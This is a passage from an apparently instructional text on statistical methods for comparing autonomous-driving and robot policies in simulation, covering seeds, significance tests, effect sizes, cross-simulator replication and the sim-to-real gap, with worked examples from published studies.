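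Models A and B drove the same scenarios, so the researchers should compare them scenario by scenario. Suppose both models collided in 3 scenarios, A alone in 7 and B alone in 13. McNemar's test uses only the 20 scenarios in which exactly one model collided. If the models were equally good, each of those collisions would be equally likely to be A's or B's. The chance that A would have 7 or fewer of the 20 is 13.2 per cent, and doubling it to allow for a difference in either direction gives p = 0.26. The approximate 95 per cent interval for B's collision rate minus A's is −2.7 to +14.7 percentage points.

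Pairing helps little here because the models mostly failed in different places. With the same totals, the p-value falls as the overlap grows:

| Both collide | A alone | B alone | Exact McNemar p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 16 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 7 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 7 | 3 | 9 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0 | 6 | 0.03 |

The overlap also affects how many scenarios the study needs. For 80 per cent power, the proportions in the second row require about 430 scenarios, and those in the last row about 130. Researchers seldom know the overlap in advance, so they can estimate it from a pilot study or plan for the number an unpaired test would require.

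### Three training seeds are very few

Many studies of driving models train three copies of each. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *MOVER*, report one of these studies with unusual care. MOVER is an addition to a driving model, meant to help it use evidence about things that hardly move, such as a waiting pedestrian. They compared it on the 220 routes of Bench2Drive with a control that spreads the extra weight evenly over the scene:

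| Training seed | MOVER | Control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.61 | 96.25 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 95.83 | 95.48 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 97.12 | 96.02 | 1.10 |

MOVER won all three comparisons, by an average of 0.60 points. The standard deviation of the differences is 0.43, so the 95 per cent interval is 0.60 ± 4.30 × 0.43/√3, or −0.47 to 1.67. The multiplier is 4.30 instead of 1.96 because three values give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. A sign test, which only counts wins, cannot give a p-value below 0.25 with three pairs, since three fair coins all land the same way a quarter of the time. Li and colleagues state that the gain is not statistically significant. Their single run of the unmodified base model also scored about a point below its published average, a larger difference than the one they were trying to measure.

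If the true standard deviation is 0.43, seven pairs would probably be enough to detect a gain of 0.60 points. But with only three values to estimate it from, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.2 and 2.7. If it were 1.0, the study would need about 24 pairs, so a pilot with three seeds is a weak basis for planning.

With two unpaired groups of three trained models, the smallest possible p-value is also limited. There are 20 ways to split six models into two groups of three, so an exact permutation test can't give a one-sided p-value below 1/20, or 0.05, as Tetteh and Fleming note for some of their comparisons. The smallest two-sided value is 0.10.

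Tests that make stronger assumptions can give smaller p-values, but those p-values may be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) trained a simulated running robot ten times with identical settings and different seeds, split the runs into two groups of five, and compared the groups with a t-test. The test gave p = 0.0016, even though the groups differed only by chance. The smallest p-value an exact permutation test can give for two groups of five is 2/252, or about 0.008. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) also warns that error rates can be inaccurate when the data do not meet a test's assumptions.

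*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* suggests at least 10 seeds and calls 30 comfortable. These are reasonable defaults, but the right number depends on how much trained models differ and on the smallest difference that matters. *Memory or a Clock?* trained both designs on the same 30 seeds, which allowed paired comparisons.

### Separating seeds from re-tests

A difference between two trained models may come from training or from the randomness of the test. Researchers can find out which by testing the same model again. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) did this with a low-cost physical robot arm that had to put a green ball in a basket. Simulator studies face the same statistical problem.

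Each test consisted of ten attempts, one for each of ten fixed arrangements of the balls. Cowling tested the same trained model twice in 12 cases. The two scores differed by an average of 2 successes out of 10, and 40 of the 120 outcomes changed between the first test and the second. If the attempts had been independent, with each pair of tests sharing its average success rate, about 44 outcomes would have changed, so success with one arrangement was a poor predictor of success on the next attempt at it. Two tests of ten attempts must differ by about six successes before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

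The training seed clearly mattered for one policy, SmolVLA. Four models trained with different seeds on 200 demonstrations succeeded in 1, 3, 4 and 7 of 10 attempts. The arm never started moving in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of those attempts (p = 0.001), and when it did start, the models succeeded about equally often. Someone who trained only one of these models could have reported a success rate as low as 10 per cent or as high as 70 per cent.

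Another policy, Diffusion Policy, appeared to get worse with more data. It succeeded in 25 of 50 attempts after training on 50 demonstrations, but in only 6 of 30 after training on 100. Fisher's test gives p = 0.009, but it treats the attempts as independent, even though each group came from only two trained models. With 100 demonstrations, one model scored 6 out of 10 and the other scored 0 out of 10 twice. With the trained model as the unit of analysis, the smallest possible two-sided p-value from a permutation test is 0.33. Cowling therefore concludes that the fall can't be separated from variation between seeds and runs.

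### Rank tests and effect sizes

Collision verdicts are yes or no, but researchers comparing test generators usually have a count from each session. These counts are often skewed, because one lucky session can find far more failures than the rest. In *A Practical Guide for Using Statistical Tests to Assess Randomized Algorithms*, Arcuri and Briand recommend the Mann–Whitney U test, which uses only the order of the results, together with the Vargha–Delaney effect size:

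Â₁₂ = P(X > Y) + ½ P(X = Y)

Here X is the result of a randomly chosen session with the first method, and Y is the result of one with the second. A value of 0.5 means that neither method tends to do better, and 1 means that the first always does better.

Suppose one generator finds 4, 6, 7, 9 and 12 failures in five sessions and another finds 3, 5, 5, 6 and 8. The first generator finds more failures in 18 of the 25 possible pairs of sessions and the same number in 1, so Â₁₂ = 18.5/25 = 0.74. The exact Mann–Whitney p-value is about 0.25. Wu and colleagues classify an Â₁₂ of 0.714 or more as a large effect, but five sessions per generator are too few to distinguish this difference from chance.

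With five sessions per method, Â₁₂ has to reach 0.92 for the test to be significant at the 0.05 level. The threshold falls to 0.77 with 10 sessions, about 0.68 with 20, and about 0.65 with 30. Ten repetitions are common in recent work. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), for example, repeats its experiments ten times and reports both significance and effect size. Ten repetitions are enough to detect a generator that nearly always outperforms the other, but they will often miss a moderate advantage. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) acknowledges that limited repetition, which it attributes to the computational demands of simulation, may weaken its results.

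With enough data, even trivial differences become statistically significant. Wu and colleagues compared two ways of training the agent that manipulates traffic around the tested car, one that combines the testing goals into a single reward and one that keeps them separate. Over all roads and pairs of goals, the methods differed significantly in how far they pushed the car towards breaking its requirements. But Â₁₂ was 0.476, meaning that a random episode from one method did better than a random episode from the other 47.6 per cent of the time, a difference Wu and colleagues rightly call negligible.

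The 100 repetitions in their study were evaluation episodes run after training. These episodes measure how much a trained agent's results vary from episode to episode, but not how much those results would change if someone trained the agent again. The tests therefore support conclusions about the trained agents more strongly than conclusions about the two training methods.

An effect size such as Â₁₂ also doesn't measure how large the differences between results are. A generator that always finds 11 failures gets a perfect score whether the other generator always finds 10 or always finds none. Researchers should report the difference in the original units as well.

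### Bootstrap intervals

The bootstrap gives an interval for almost any measure, including ones with no convenient formula, such as a median driving score. To compare two training methods, researchers can follow these steps:

1. Draw trained models from the first method's set at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set. Some will appear twice and others not at all.
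2. Do the same for the second method.
3. Calculate the difference between the two averages.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the differences.

The researchers must resample the unit of analysis. Tetteh and Fleming resampled trained models and kept each model's episodes together. For the claim about A and B, the researchers would resample scenarios and keep A's and B's results for each scenario together.

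The bootstrap can't make up for a tiny sample. In Tetteh and Fleming's easiest setting, with three trained models per method, the rate of very costly episodes was 18.7 points higher with the extra reward. The bootstrap interval of 5.3 to 35.3 points excludes zero, but it is probably too narrow, because resampling three values can never produce an average outside their range. Tetteh and Fleming point out that this difference could not have been significant under the exact test.

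### Many comparisons

If researchers run 20 independent tests and no real differences exist, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Cowling ran 20 tests of whether seeds differed. One, for a policy called ACT, gave p = 0.049, and Cowling notes that about one such result is expected by chance.

Holm's method, which Wu and colleagues used, limits the risk of false positives across multiple tests. With m tests, the researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest, then compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. They stop at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold and count only the earlier ones as significant.

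In *MOVER*, for example, Li and colleagues made four comparisons, testing driving score and success rate against each of two controls. Only one interval excluded zero, a gain in success rate of 0.37 to 2.97 percentage points, which corresponds to p = 0.03. Holm's method would require the smallest of the four p-values to be below 0.0125, so this gain would not be significant either.

A correction for multiple comparisons works only if it covers every comparison the researchers made, including those they left out of the paper. It is simpler to name one main measure and one main comparison before the study starts and describe the rest as exploratory.

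Choosing the best of many candidates, like the best of A's 20 settings earlier, is also a form of multiple comparison. In *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a program to search for better designs of a navigation agent. One chosen design beat the original by 4 percentage points on the episodes used in the search, but did 9 points worse on episodes the search had not used. Averaging three passes over each set of episodes did not prevent this.

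### Deciding when to stop

Suppose the researchers test after every 100 scenarios and stop as soon as p drops below 0.05. If A and B are equally good, five tests give about a 14 per cent chance of a false positive, and ten give about 19 per cent. The simplest remedy is to fix the number of scenarios in advance and test once. *Memory or a Clock?* records its plan together with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the plan, and its software will not continue an experiment if the plan has changed.

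Researchers who need the option of stopping early can plan a fixed number of looks at the data. With five equally spaced looks, Pocock's method counts a result as significant at any look where p is below about 0.016, which keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5 per cent.

A sequential probability ratio test lets a team decide after each run whether to stop testing. Suppose the team wants to know whether a model fails in 1 per cent of scenarios or 3 per cent. It starts with a likelihood ratio of 1, then multiplies it by 3 after each failure (0.03/0.01) and by 0.98 after each pass (0.97/0.99). It concludes that the failure rate is 3 per cent if the ratio reaches 16, and 1 per cent if the ratio falls to 0.21. These limits give a risk of about 5 per cent of wrongly choosing the higher rate and about 20 per cent of wrongly choosing the lower. Three failures in the first 28 runs would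 end the test, as would passes in all of the first 77.

These calculations hold only if the team draws each scenario independently. The 77 passes support a failure rate of 1 per cent over one of 3 per cent, but they don't prove that the rate is as low as 1 per cent. Zhao and colleagues list when to stop testing and how to estimate the remaining risk among the unsettled questions in scenario-based testing.

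### A non-significant result does not show equality

The p-value of 0.26 does not mean that A and B are equally safe, because the interval for their difference includes 14 percentage points as well as zero. A difference of 14 points would matter a great deal.

Showing that two models are practically equal can take more runs than finding a difference between them. To show equality, researchers first choose the largest difference they would regard as unimportant, then check whether the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin in both directions. A 90 per cent interval gives a 5 per cent risk of wrongly declaring equality. If A and B both truly collided in 13 per cent of scenarios, an unpaired study would need about 775 scenarios per model for an 80 per cent chance of showing equality within 5 percentage points, and about 2,150 to show it within 3.

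The same reasoning applies to a claim that a change does no harm. Li and colleagues conclude that their method transfers to a second planner without making it worse. Their interval rules out a loss of more than half a point in driving score against the evenly weighted control, so it supports their conclusion if a loss of up to half a point is acceptable.

When events are rare, it is particularly easy to mistake a lack of evidence for a lack of difference. In an open-loop test on nuScenes, MOVER's planned paths led to 18 collisions in 15,357 checks, compared with 29 and 31 for two control models. That is 38 per cent fewer than the first control, but exact binomial tests against the two controls give p = 0.14 and 0.09. These p-values are too low because the tests treat the checks as independent. Each plan is checked one, two and three seconds ahead, so a single bad plan can count three times,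 and consecutive moments come from the same scene. Li and colleagues also trained each model only once. Their results therefore neither establish that MOVER plans more safely nor suggest that the models are equally safe.

### No failures in n runs

Suppose an improved version of A drives 100 new scenarios without a collision. If its true collision rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, with n = 100. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5 per cent:

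(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. With 100 runs the bound is 3 per cent (2.95 per cent without the approximation). Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 requires about 3,000 runs without a failure. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

The bound applies to scenarios drawn at random from the same source as those in the test, so a stress set needs reweighting before the bound applies to ordinary driving. It doesn't apply if developers found a failure, repaired the model and reran the scenarios they had used for the repair.

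The value of n depends on the unit of analysis here too. Cowling's ACT policy started moving in all 300 attempts, and the upper bound of 3/300 suggests that it freezes in at most 1 per cent of attempts. But those attempts came from 20 trained models, and SmolVLA's results show that a tendency to freeze can be specific to one trained model. The upper bound on the share of ACT models that would tend to freeze is about 14 per cent, because n is then at most 20.

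## Repeating the result in a second simulator

With enough scenarios, researchers could establish that A collides less often than B in the simulator they used. But every run would share the same rendering, tyre physics and simulated traffic. If the simulator draws pedestrians with unusually sharp outlines, and A's network relies on sharp outlines, A will keep its lead however many scenarios they run, but lose it in a simulator that draws pedestrians differently.

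Repeating the scenarios in a second simulator tests whether A's lead depends on the choice of simulator. If A still leads, its lead probably doesn't depend on a feature that only one simulator has. If the lead disappears, some difference between the two set-ups affects the result, but the comparison doesn't show which simulator is closer to reality.

### Translating the experiment

The second simulator will have its own maps, units and interfaces, so the researchers first have to rebuild the experiment in it. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and Tonella (2026), in *PCLA-Bridge*, ran eight driving agents written for CARLA in three other simulators without changing the agents. A small adapter for each simulator converted the data going in and the commands coming out. For A and B, the steps might be:

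1. Translate the scenario, including the shape of the road, the starting positions and speeds, and the event that makes a pedestrian step out.
2. Align the sensors. AlpaSim, one of the three simulators, supplied no laser scans, so the software filled the missing data with zeros. Four of the agents normally use laser scans, and a failure without them is weak evidence of how those agents drive with a working scanner.
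3. Align the timing, including how often each sensor reports and whether the simulator waits for the driver.
4. Align the vehicle's mass, steering range and brakes, and convert the commands. AlpaSim expects a planned path instead of steering and pedal commands. The adapter turned each command into a short arc, which AlpaSim's own controller then followed, so the car's behaviour depended on that controller too.
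5. Drive a few simple manoeuvres whose outcome is known, such as a left turn or a stop from 50 km/h. Errors in translation can be very basic. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues had to correct a reversed sign that made the car's position in AlpaSim inconsistent with the GPS signal sent to the agent.
6. Run every scenario several times in both simulators, to separate disagreement between them from flakiness within each, and then classify the results.

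An agent can run in a new simulator without having been translated well. In the easier of two scenes, SimLingo covered 130 metres in MetaDrive, 80 in AlpaSim and none in AWSIM, a simulator made for the Autoware stack. The scenes differed between simulators, so these distances don't measure safety. A collision count would be no better, because SimLingo would look very safe in AWSIM, where it didn't move.

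### PreScan and Pro-SiVIC

Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, compared two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, using PeVi, a pedestrian-detection system that warns the driver but does not brake. A car drove along a straight road while a pedestrian crossed from the right, and a genetic search varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting position, direction and speed.

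Moving the experiment to Pro-SiVIC took considerable work during a two-month research visit. The team removed buildings and shadows to make the scenes as similar as possible, but the pedestrians still wore different clothes and ran differently. PeVi also missed about one in five messages from Pro-SiVIC, so the team ran each scenario in Pro-SiVIC 20 times and used the most frequent result.

The search produced 400 scenarios in each simulator, all of them collisions or near misses. The totals were almost the same: PeVi failed to detect the pedestrian in 229 of the PreScan scenarios and 236 of the Pro-SiVIC ones. Borg and colleagues then ran each set in the other simulator:

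| Original result → result in the other simulator | PreScan scenarios | Pro-SiVIC scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Missed → missed | 78 | 212 |
| Missed → detected | 45 | 0 |
| Missed → no longer a near miss | 106 | 24 |
| Detected → missed | 38 | 0 |
| Detected → detected | 114 | 64 |
| Detected → no longer a near miss | 19 | 100 |

Only 34 per cent of the failures found in PreScan recurred in Pro-SiVIC, while 90 per cent of those found in Pro-SiVIC recurred in PreScan. If we count everything except a missed pedestrian as a pass, Cohen's kappa is about 0.11 for the PreScan scenarios, barely better than chance, and 0.88 for the Pro-SiVIC scenarios. Comparing only the totals of 229 and 236 would have hidden this disagreement between the simulators.

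Because PeVi never brakes, its output could not have changed how close the car came to the pedestrian. Yet 125 of the PreScan scenarios were no longer near misses in Pro-SiVIC, and at least 121 of those had been collisions in PreScan. The cause must be either a difference in how the simulators move cars and people or a mistake in translating the scenarios from one to the other. If the car and pedestrian are both meant to move at constant speed, researchers could use geometry to calculate the smallest distance between them and check which simulator departs from it, without running PeVi.

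The best predictor of PeVi's failures also differed between the two simulators. It was a car speed above 68 km/h in PreScan, and the pedestrian's direction and speed in Pro-SiVIC. The only clear pattern in both was that PeVi missed every pedestrian when the car travelled at 72 km/h or more, so this is the weakness to investigate first.

Borg and colleagues recommend guiding searches with measures that depend little on a simulator's sensor models. Of their three measures, the distance between the pedestrian and PeVi's warning area was the most consistent, and time to collision, which came from the simulated sensor, was the least. The advice is sensible for making searches repeatable, but consistency does not ensure construct validity, and researchers studying a pedestrian detector still have to measure detection even if the simulators disagree about it.

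### Digital siblings

In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) used two general-purpose simulators, BeamNG and Udacity, to predict failures in a digital twin, which is a simulator built to copy one particular vehicle. They called BeamNG and Udacity "digital siblings". The digital twin was the DonkeyCar simulator, which copies a 1:16-scale electric car.

They tested three lane-keeping networks. They trained each network twice, once on ordinary simulator images and once on images altered to look like photographs, which gave six models. To compare failures, they used feature maps, grids that group roads by their number of turns and their sharpest curve. Each cell records the share of its roads on which the car left its lane. They built the combined map in four steps:

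1. Search for difficult roads separately in BeamNG and Udacity, and place them on two maps.
2. Migrate the roads by running BeamNG's in Udacity and Udacity's in BeamNG.
3. Pool the results, so that each simulator has a map containing the same roads in the same cells.
4. Merge the maps by multiplying the failure shares in matching cells: p = p_BeamNG × p_Udacity.

For one network, roads with three turns and a curvature of 0.25 caused failures in Udacity but none in BeamNG, so the product of the two failure rates was zero. The car didn't fail on these roads on the twin either. Roads with one turn and a curvature of 0.23 caused a failure every time in both Udacity and BeamNG, and half the time on the twin.

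The product of the BeamNG and Udacity failure rates is a cautious warning score, not an estimate of the twin's failure rate. If a model fails on half the roads in BeamNG, Udacity and the twin, the merged map gives 0.25 rather than 0.5. It also gives 0.25 if the model fails on one half of the roads in BeamNG and the other half in Udacity, even though no road causes a failure in both. Counting the roads on which the model fails in both simulators would avoid this problem.

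The table shows how well each map's failure shares correlated with the twin's:

| Network and training images | BeamNG | Udacity | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave-2, simulated | 0.650 | 0.583 | 0.710 |
| Chauffeur, simulated | 0.733 | 0.588 | 0.700 |
| Epoch, simulated | 0.561 | 0.428 | 0.571 |
| Dave-2, photo-like | 0.391 | 0.377 | 0.457 |
| Chauffeur, photo-like | 0.417 | 0.337 | 0.422 |
| Epoch, photo-like | 0.469 | 0.521 | 0.450 |

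The merged map beat both siblings for four of the six models, but never by more than 0.07 over the better one. When Biagiola and colleagues used the car's greatest distance from the lane centre instead of failures, BeamNG alone correlated better with the twin for all six models than the merged map did. Merging therefore mainly protects against relying on the worse simulator, which is useful because a team without a digital twin can't tell which one is worse.

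### Searching in two simulators at once

In the sibling method, each search can spend hours on roads that cause failures in only one simulator. In *Simulator Ensembles*, Sorokin and colleagues instead ran every road in two simulators during the search, and favoured roads on which the car strayed far from its lane in both, by similar amounts. They tested three lane-keeping models on each pair of the BeamNG, DonkeyCar and Udacity simulators: DAVE-2, ViT (a transformer) and TCP (which combines camera images with a planned path).

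They then reran a sample of the failures five times in each simulator that the search had not used, and called a failure valid if it occurred every time. The validity rate, which is the share of sampled failures that were valid, averaged 70 per cent for searches in two simulators, 65 per cent for the sibling method and 47 per cent for searches in one simulator.

The check was harder to pass for single-simulator searches, which had two unused simulators instead of one. Their failures had to recur in all ten reruns, while failures from the other searches had to recur in only five. A road that causes a failure 95 per cent of the time in every simulator has a 77 per cent chance of causing one in all five reruns, but only a 60 per cent chance in all ten. The check itself may therefore account for some of the gap between 70 and 47 per cent.

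The best pair of simulators depended on the driving model. BeamNG with DonkeyCar had validity rates of 99 per cent for DAVE-2 and 98 per cent for ViT, but only about 26 per cent for TCP. BeamNG with Udacity had rates of 80 per cent for TCP and 55 per cent for DAVE-2. A team therefore can't assume that the best pair from another study will suit its own model.

The rates near 100 per cent may also be partly due to Udacity, the simulator used to confirm those failures. Sorokin and colleagues noticed that its car could not steer as sharply as the cars in the other two simulators. A car with weak steering leaves its lane on many difficult roads, so many failures would be repeated in Udacity whatever had caused them originally. The researchers had checked that all the models could complete 16 predefined roads in every simulator, which rules out severe mismatches. A stronger check would be to test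 the car in Udacity on difficult roads that it had passed in both BeamNG and DonkeyCar. If it failed on most of those too, failing in Udacity would be little evidence that a failure found in another simulator was not specific to that simulator.

### A cheap simulator and a costly one

*SimFusion* uses a second simulator to save time. Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in both a fast and a detailed simulator, and trained a classifier to predict from a scenario's settings whether the two would produce the same test verdict. During the search for failures, they ran a scenario in the fast simulator if the predicted probability of agreement was above 0.8, and in the detailed one otherwise. They reran failures from the fast simulator in the detailed one before counting them.

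The simulators agreed on 78.5 per cent of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3 per cent for FrenetiX, a motion planner. Nearly all of this agreement was on passes, and only 1.7 per cent of scenarios failed in both. A program that reported a pass every time, without simulating anything, would have agreed with the detailed simulator about as often, or more. (The published figures conflict on the type of disagreement. The text says that the fast simulators missed failures more often than they raised false alarms, but the reported precision and recall imply the opposite.)

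*SimFusion* still found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as searching in the detailed simulator alone, with 31 per cent fewer detailed runs. Sorokin and colleagues credit the classifier, but it found only 17 per cent more failures than choosing a simulator at random for Autoware Mini, and 22 per cent more for FrenetiX. By those figures, random choice would have found about 1.8 and 2.2 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone, so most of the gain came from mixing the simulators.

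When Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of tests passed in the fast simulator and reran them in the detailed simulator, 20 per cent of the emergency-braking tests and 16 per cent of the FrenetiX tests failed. This unreliability is acceptable in a search for failures, but using the passes to estimate a failure rate would make the system look too safe.

### Changing only the vehicle model

Replacing a whole simulator changes the rendering, physics and timing together. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving*, first presented in 2024 and posted in February 2026, describes a more controlled experiment that changed only the vehicle-dynamics model, which calculates how a racing car responds to commands. The car's motion controller and planned path stayed the same. The researchers ran each model 30 times and compared the car's greatest sideways distance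 from its path with data from a real lap at Monza, where the car reached 267 km/h.

The most detailed model was wrong by about 0.1 metres on average. Ignoring how weight shifts between the wheels doubled the error to about 0.2 metres. Models with simplified tyres were wrong by 0.3 to 0.4 metres, or more than 40 per cent, and so was a single-track model, which merges the left and right wheels. All the simplified models tended to underestimate the real distance, so they made the controller look more accurate than it was.

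The researchers then varied the speed and compared the other models with the detailed one. Most simplifications had a much larger effect as the car approached the limit of its grip. Near that limit, reducing tyre grip by 10 per cent had more than 18 times the effect of any simplification. At low accelerations, the same reduction had the smallest effect of all the changes. A detailed simulator with the wrong tyre grip can therefore predict an emergency swerve less accurately than a simpler one with the right grip, though the error may not matter for gentle driving.

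The researchers had fitted the detailed model's unknown values to recorded data from the car, which gave that model an advantage in the comparison with the real lap. They also had only one real lap, and a very stiff racing car may respond differently from a family car. But because they changed only the vehicle model, they could attribute the differences to it.

### Shared errors

Two simulators can agree because they make the same mistake. Suppose that 60 per cent of the failures found in one simulator are genuine and the other 40 per cent are artefacts of the simulation. A second simulator reproduces 90 per cent of the genuine failures. If it reproduces only 10 per cent of the artefacts, a failure that recurs is genuine with a probability of

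0.6 × 0.9/(0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.93

If the simulators share the faulty part and the second one reproduces 80 per cent of the artefacts, the probability that a repeated result is real is only 0.63, barely higher than before the check.

Researchers can look for shared errors by checking whether the two set-ups use the same game engine, physics method, map, traffic rules, adapter and scoring program. Udacity and DonkeyCar, for example, both use the Unity engine and rigid-body physics, while BeamNG models a car as masses joined by springs. If a failure in Udacity or DonkeyCar might depend on rigid-body physics, repeating it in BeamNG is stronger evidence than repeating it in the other Unity simulator. A shared engine doesn't guarantee similar results, though. In the digital-siblings study, BeamNG's failures matched DonkeyCar's better than Udacity's did for five of the six models.

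A list cannot reveal the same error made independently by two teams. To find one, researchers need to compare both simulators with something outside them, such as a measured braking distance. For example, both simulated cars might stop from 50 km/h in 10 metres when the real car needs 14.

### Poor translation

When simulators disagree, researchers should first compare each run with the written scenario. If the scenario specifies a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second and the pedestrian walks at 2 in one simulator, the translation is wrong, and the run isn't a repeat of the experiment. If both runs match the scenario, the disagreement comes from something the scenario leaves open, such as tyre grip or the pedestrian's clothes. The conclusion then depends on that detail, and the researchers have learned something about the conclusion's external validity.

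Suppose that A collides 11 times in the second simulator and B also collides 11 times, with 10 of B's original 16 collisions gone. The researchers could look for the reason as follows:

1. Remove both driving models and send the same fixed steering and brake commands to the car in each simulator. If the paths differ, check the units and vehicle settings, and then the physics. The *SimFusion* team similarly compared recorded paths between simulators before its main study.
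2. Place the car at the same positions in both simulators, and feed the images to B's network. If its steering differs although the positions match, the camera settings or the rendering are responsible.
3. Compare when each image arrived and when each command took effect.
4. Correct any mismatch and rerun all the scenarios with both models, including those on which the simulators agreed. Correcting only the disagreements would make the simulators look more consistent than they are.
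5. If the disagreement remains, change one part at a time within one simulator, as the Monza study did.

Disagreements close to a pass threshold deserve less attention because a tiny difference in driving can change the verdict, as with flaky scenarios. In *Simulator Ensembles*, the disagreements that a classifier predicted lay mostly between groups of roads that passed and groups that failed.

### When a second simulator is worth its cost

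Preparing the second simulator usually takes far more work than running it. For A and B, repeating 100 scenarios once each at five minutes per run takes about 17 hours. Borg and colleagues spent part of a two-month visit preparing one straight road. Once the scenarios work in the second simulator, it makes sense to rerun all of them. Rerunning only the collisions would miss failures that occur only in the second simulator. In Borg's study, PeVi missed 38 pedestrians in Pro-SiVIC that it had detected in PreScan.

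If a full repeat would take too long, researchers can rerun all the collisions and a random sample of the passes. Such a check can add little time to a large search. In *Simulator Ensembles*, the searches took about 1,400 hours, and validating more than 6,000 failures took just over 25 more.

A fast simulator that guides the search must also save more time than it takes to prepare. In the emergency-braking tests, *SimFusion* needed 44 seconds of search per confirmed failure, compared with about 142 for the detailed simulator alone. Collecting the paired runs to train the classifier took another 7.4 hours. Spread over six searches, the collection time raised the average to 62 seconds per failure. For a single search, the average would have been about 152 seconds, slightly slower than the detailed simulator alone.

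A second simulator is most useful when a claim is meant to hold beyond the first simulator and the result could plausibly depend on the first simulator's rendering, physics or traffic. It adds little if it shares the part in doubt or cannot represent it. For example, a simulator without laser scans cannot check a laser-based detector. If the only doubt about A and B is tyre grip, changing the grip in the original simulator is quicker and gives a clearer answer.

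## Checking the result against the physical system

If one system outperforms another in two simulators, the result may still not hold on the road, because both simulators may differ from the road in the same way. The reality gap is the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and in the physical world, and researchers can measure it only by running the physical system. Physical runs are slow and sometimes dangerous, so most published comparisons use small cars or tabletop robot arms and include few runs.

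### Three parts of the reality gap

A simulated camera image usually lacks some of the noise, glare and background clutter of a real one, so a network trained on one kind of image may make errors on the other.

The second part is actuation and physics, or how motors, brakes, tyres and objects respond to commands. A simulated car might turn more tightly than the physical car for the same steering command, or a simulated gripper might hold a cup that the physical gripper would drop.

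The third part is the behaviour of others, such as a real pedestrian who steps back where a scripted one would keep walking.

The effects of simulated sensing and simulated actuation are hard to separate in a closed loop, because a car that turns too tightly also sees different images afterwards. Researchers can separate them by replacing one part of the simulation at a time with its physical counterpart. In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, a physical car drives around an empty hall while the simulator supplies its sensor data, so the actuation is real but the sensing is simulated. In a mixed-reality test, the car uses its own camera, and software adds virtual obstacles to the images.

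None of the physical studies described below includes moving traffic or pedestrians, so they leave the third part of the gap unmeasured.

### Same rate, same ranking or same failures

"The simulator is realistic" can mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Same failure rate | A fails in 10 per cent of these scenarios on the road too | Physical runs of a random sample of the scenarios |
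| Same ranking | A fails less often than B on the road too | Physical runs of several systems |
| Same kinds of failure | A misses pedestrians at dusk on the road too | Physical repeats of simulated failures and of some simulated passes |

A simulator can correctly predict how two systems rank, how often they fail or the conditions in which they fail without getting all three right. Suppose systems A and B fail in 10 and 16 per cent of simulated runs. If they fail in 20 and 32 per cent of physical runs, the simulator ranks them correctly but gives half the true rates. If A fails in 10 per cent of both simulated and physical runs, but at dusk in one and in rain in the other, the rate is right but an engineer relying on the simulator would repair the wrong fault.

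In 2025 Woodlief, Sullivan and Elbaum argued in *Realism Constructs for ADS Simulation Testing* that existing measures of the distance between simulation and reality give no basis for judging whether a simulated test is valid. An image can look more like a photograph without making the test more informative. They want a measure that shows whether a test or test method will produce failures that transfer to the road, and whether it will miss failures because the simulator lacks fidelity. They set requirements for such a measure but leave building it to future work.

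A gap between simulated and physical results is a problem of construct validity if the doubt is whether a simulated collision represents a real one at all. If the simulated result is sound but might not hold on another surface or with another camera, the threat is to external validity.

### Mind the Gap!

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared a 1:16-scale car with its digital twin. They trained three lane-keeping network designs, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, once on 30 laps of the physical track and once on 30 laps of the simulated copy. All six models drove 50 laps without leaving the road.

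The physical car could not measure its position in the lane, so the team trained another network to estimate it from camera images, with an average error of 2.3 centimetres on a track 52 centimetres wide. In normal driving, the distributions of steering angles in simulation and on the physical track were statistically indistinguishable, but the distributions of lane position were not. Comparing only the steering angles would have overstated how closely the digital twin matched the physical car.

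To provoke failures, they altered the camera images during 642 one-lap runs, half of them physical. Most runs used one of 19 corruptions, such as blur or painted-on fog, at one of five strengths. The others used an adversarial pattern, which is an image pattern computed to push the network's steering in a chosen direction. These failure rates, calculated from their counts, pool the three designs and include laps on which the car left the road but recovered:

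| Change to the image | Runs in each world | Failed in simulation | Failed physically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 75% | 72% |
| Blur | 75 | 72% | 83% |
| Weather | 60 | 93% | 88% |
| Brightness, contrast, saturation | 45 | 60% | 84% |
| Lower resolution | 45 | 33% | 22% |
| All corruptions | 285 | 69% | 72% |
| Adversarial pattern | 36 | 89% | 61% |

The overall failure rates under corruptions are close in simulation and on the physical car only because differences in opposite directions partly cancel out. The simulator greatly understated the danger of changes in brightness, contrast and saturation, and overstated the danger of adversarial patterns. With an adversarial pattern, Chauffeur failed in 8 of 12 simulated runs and in none of the physical runs.

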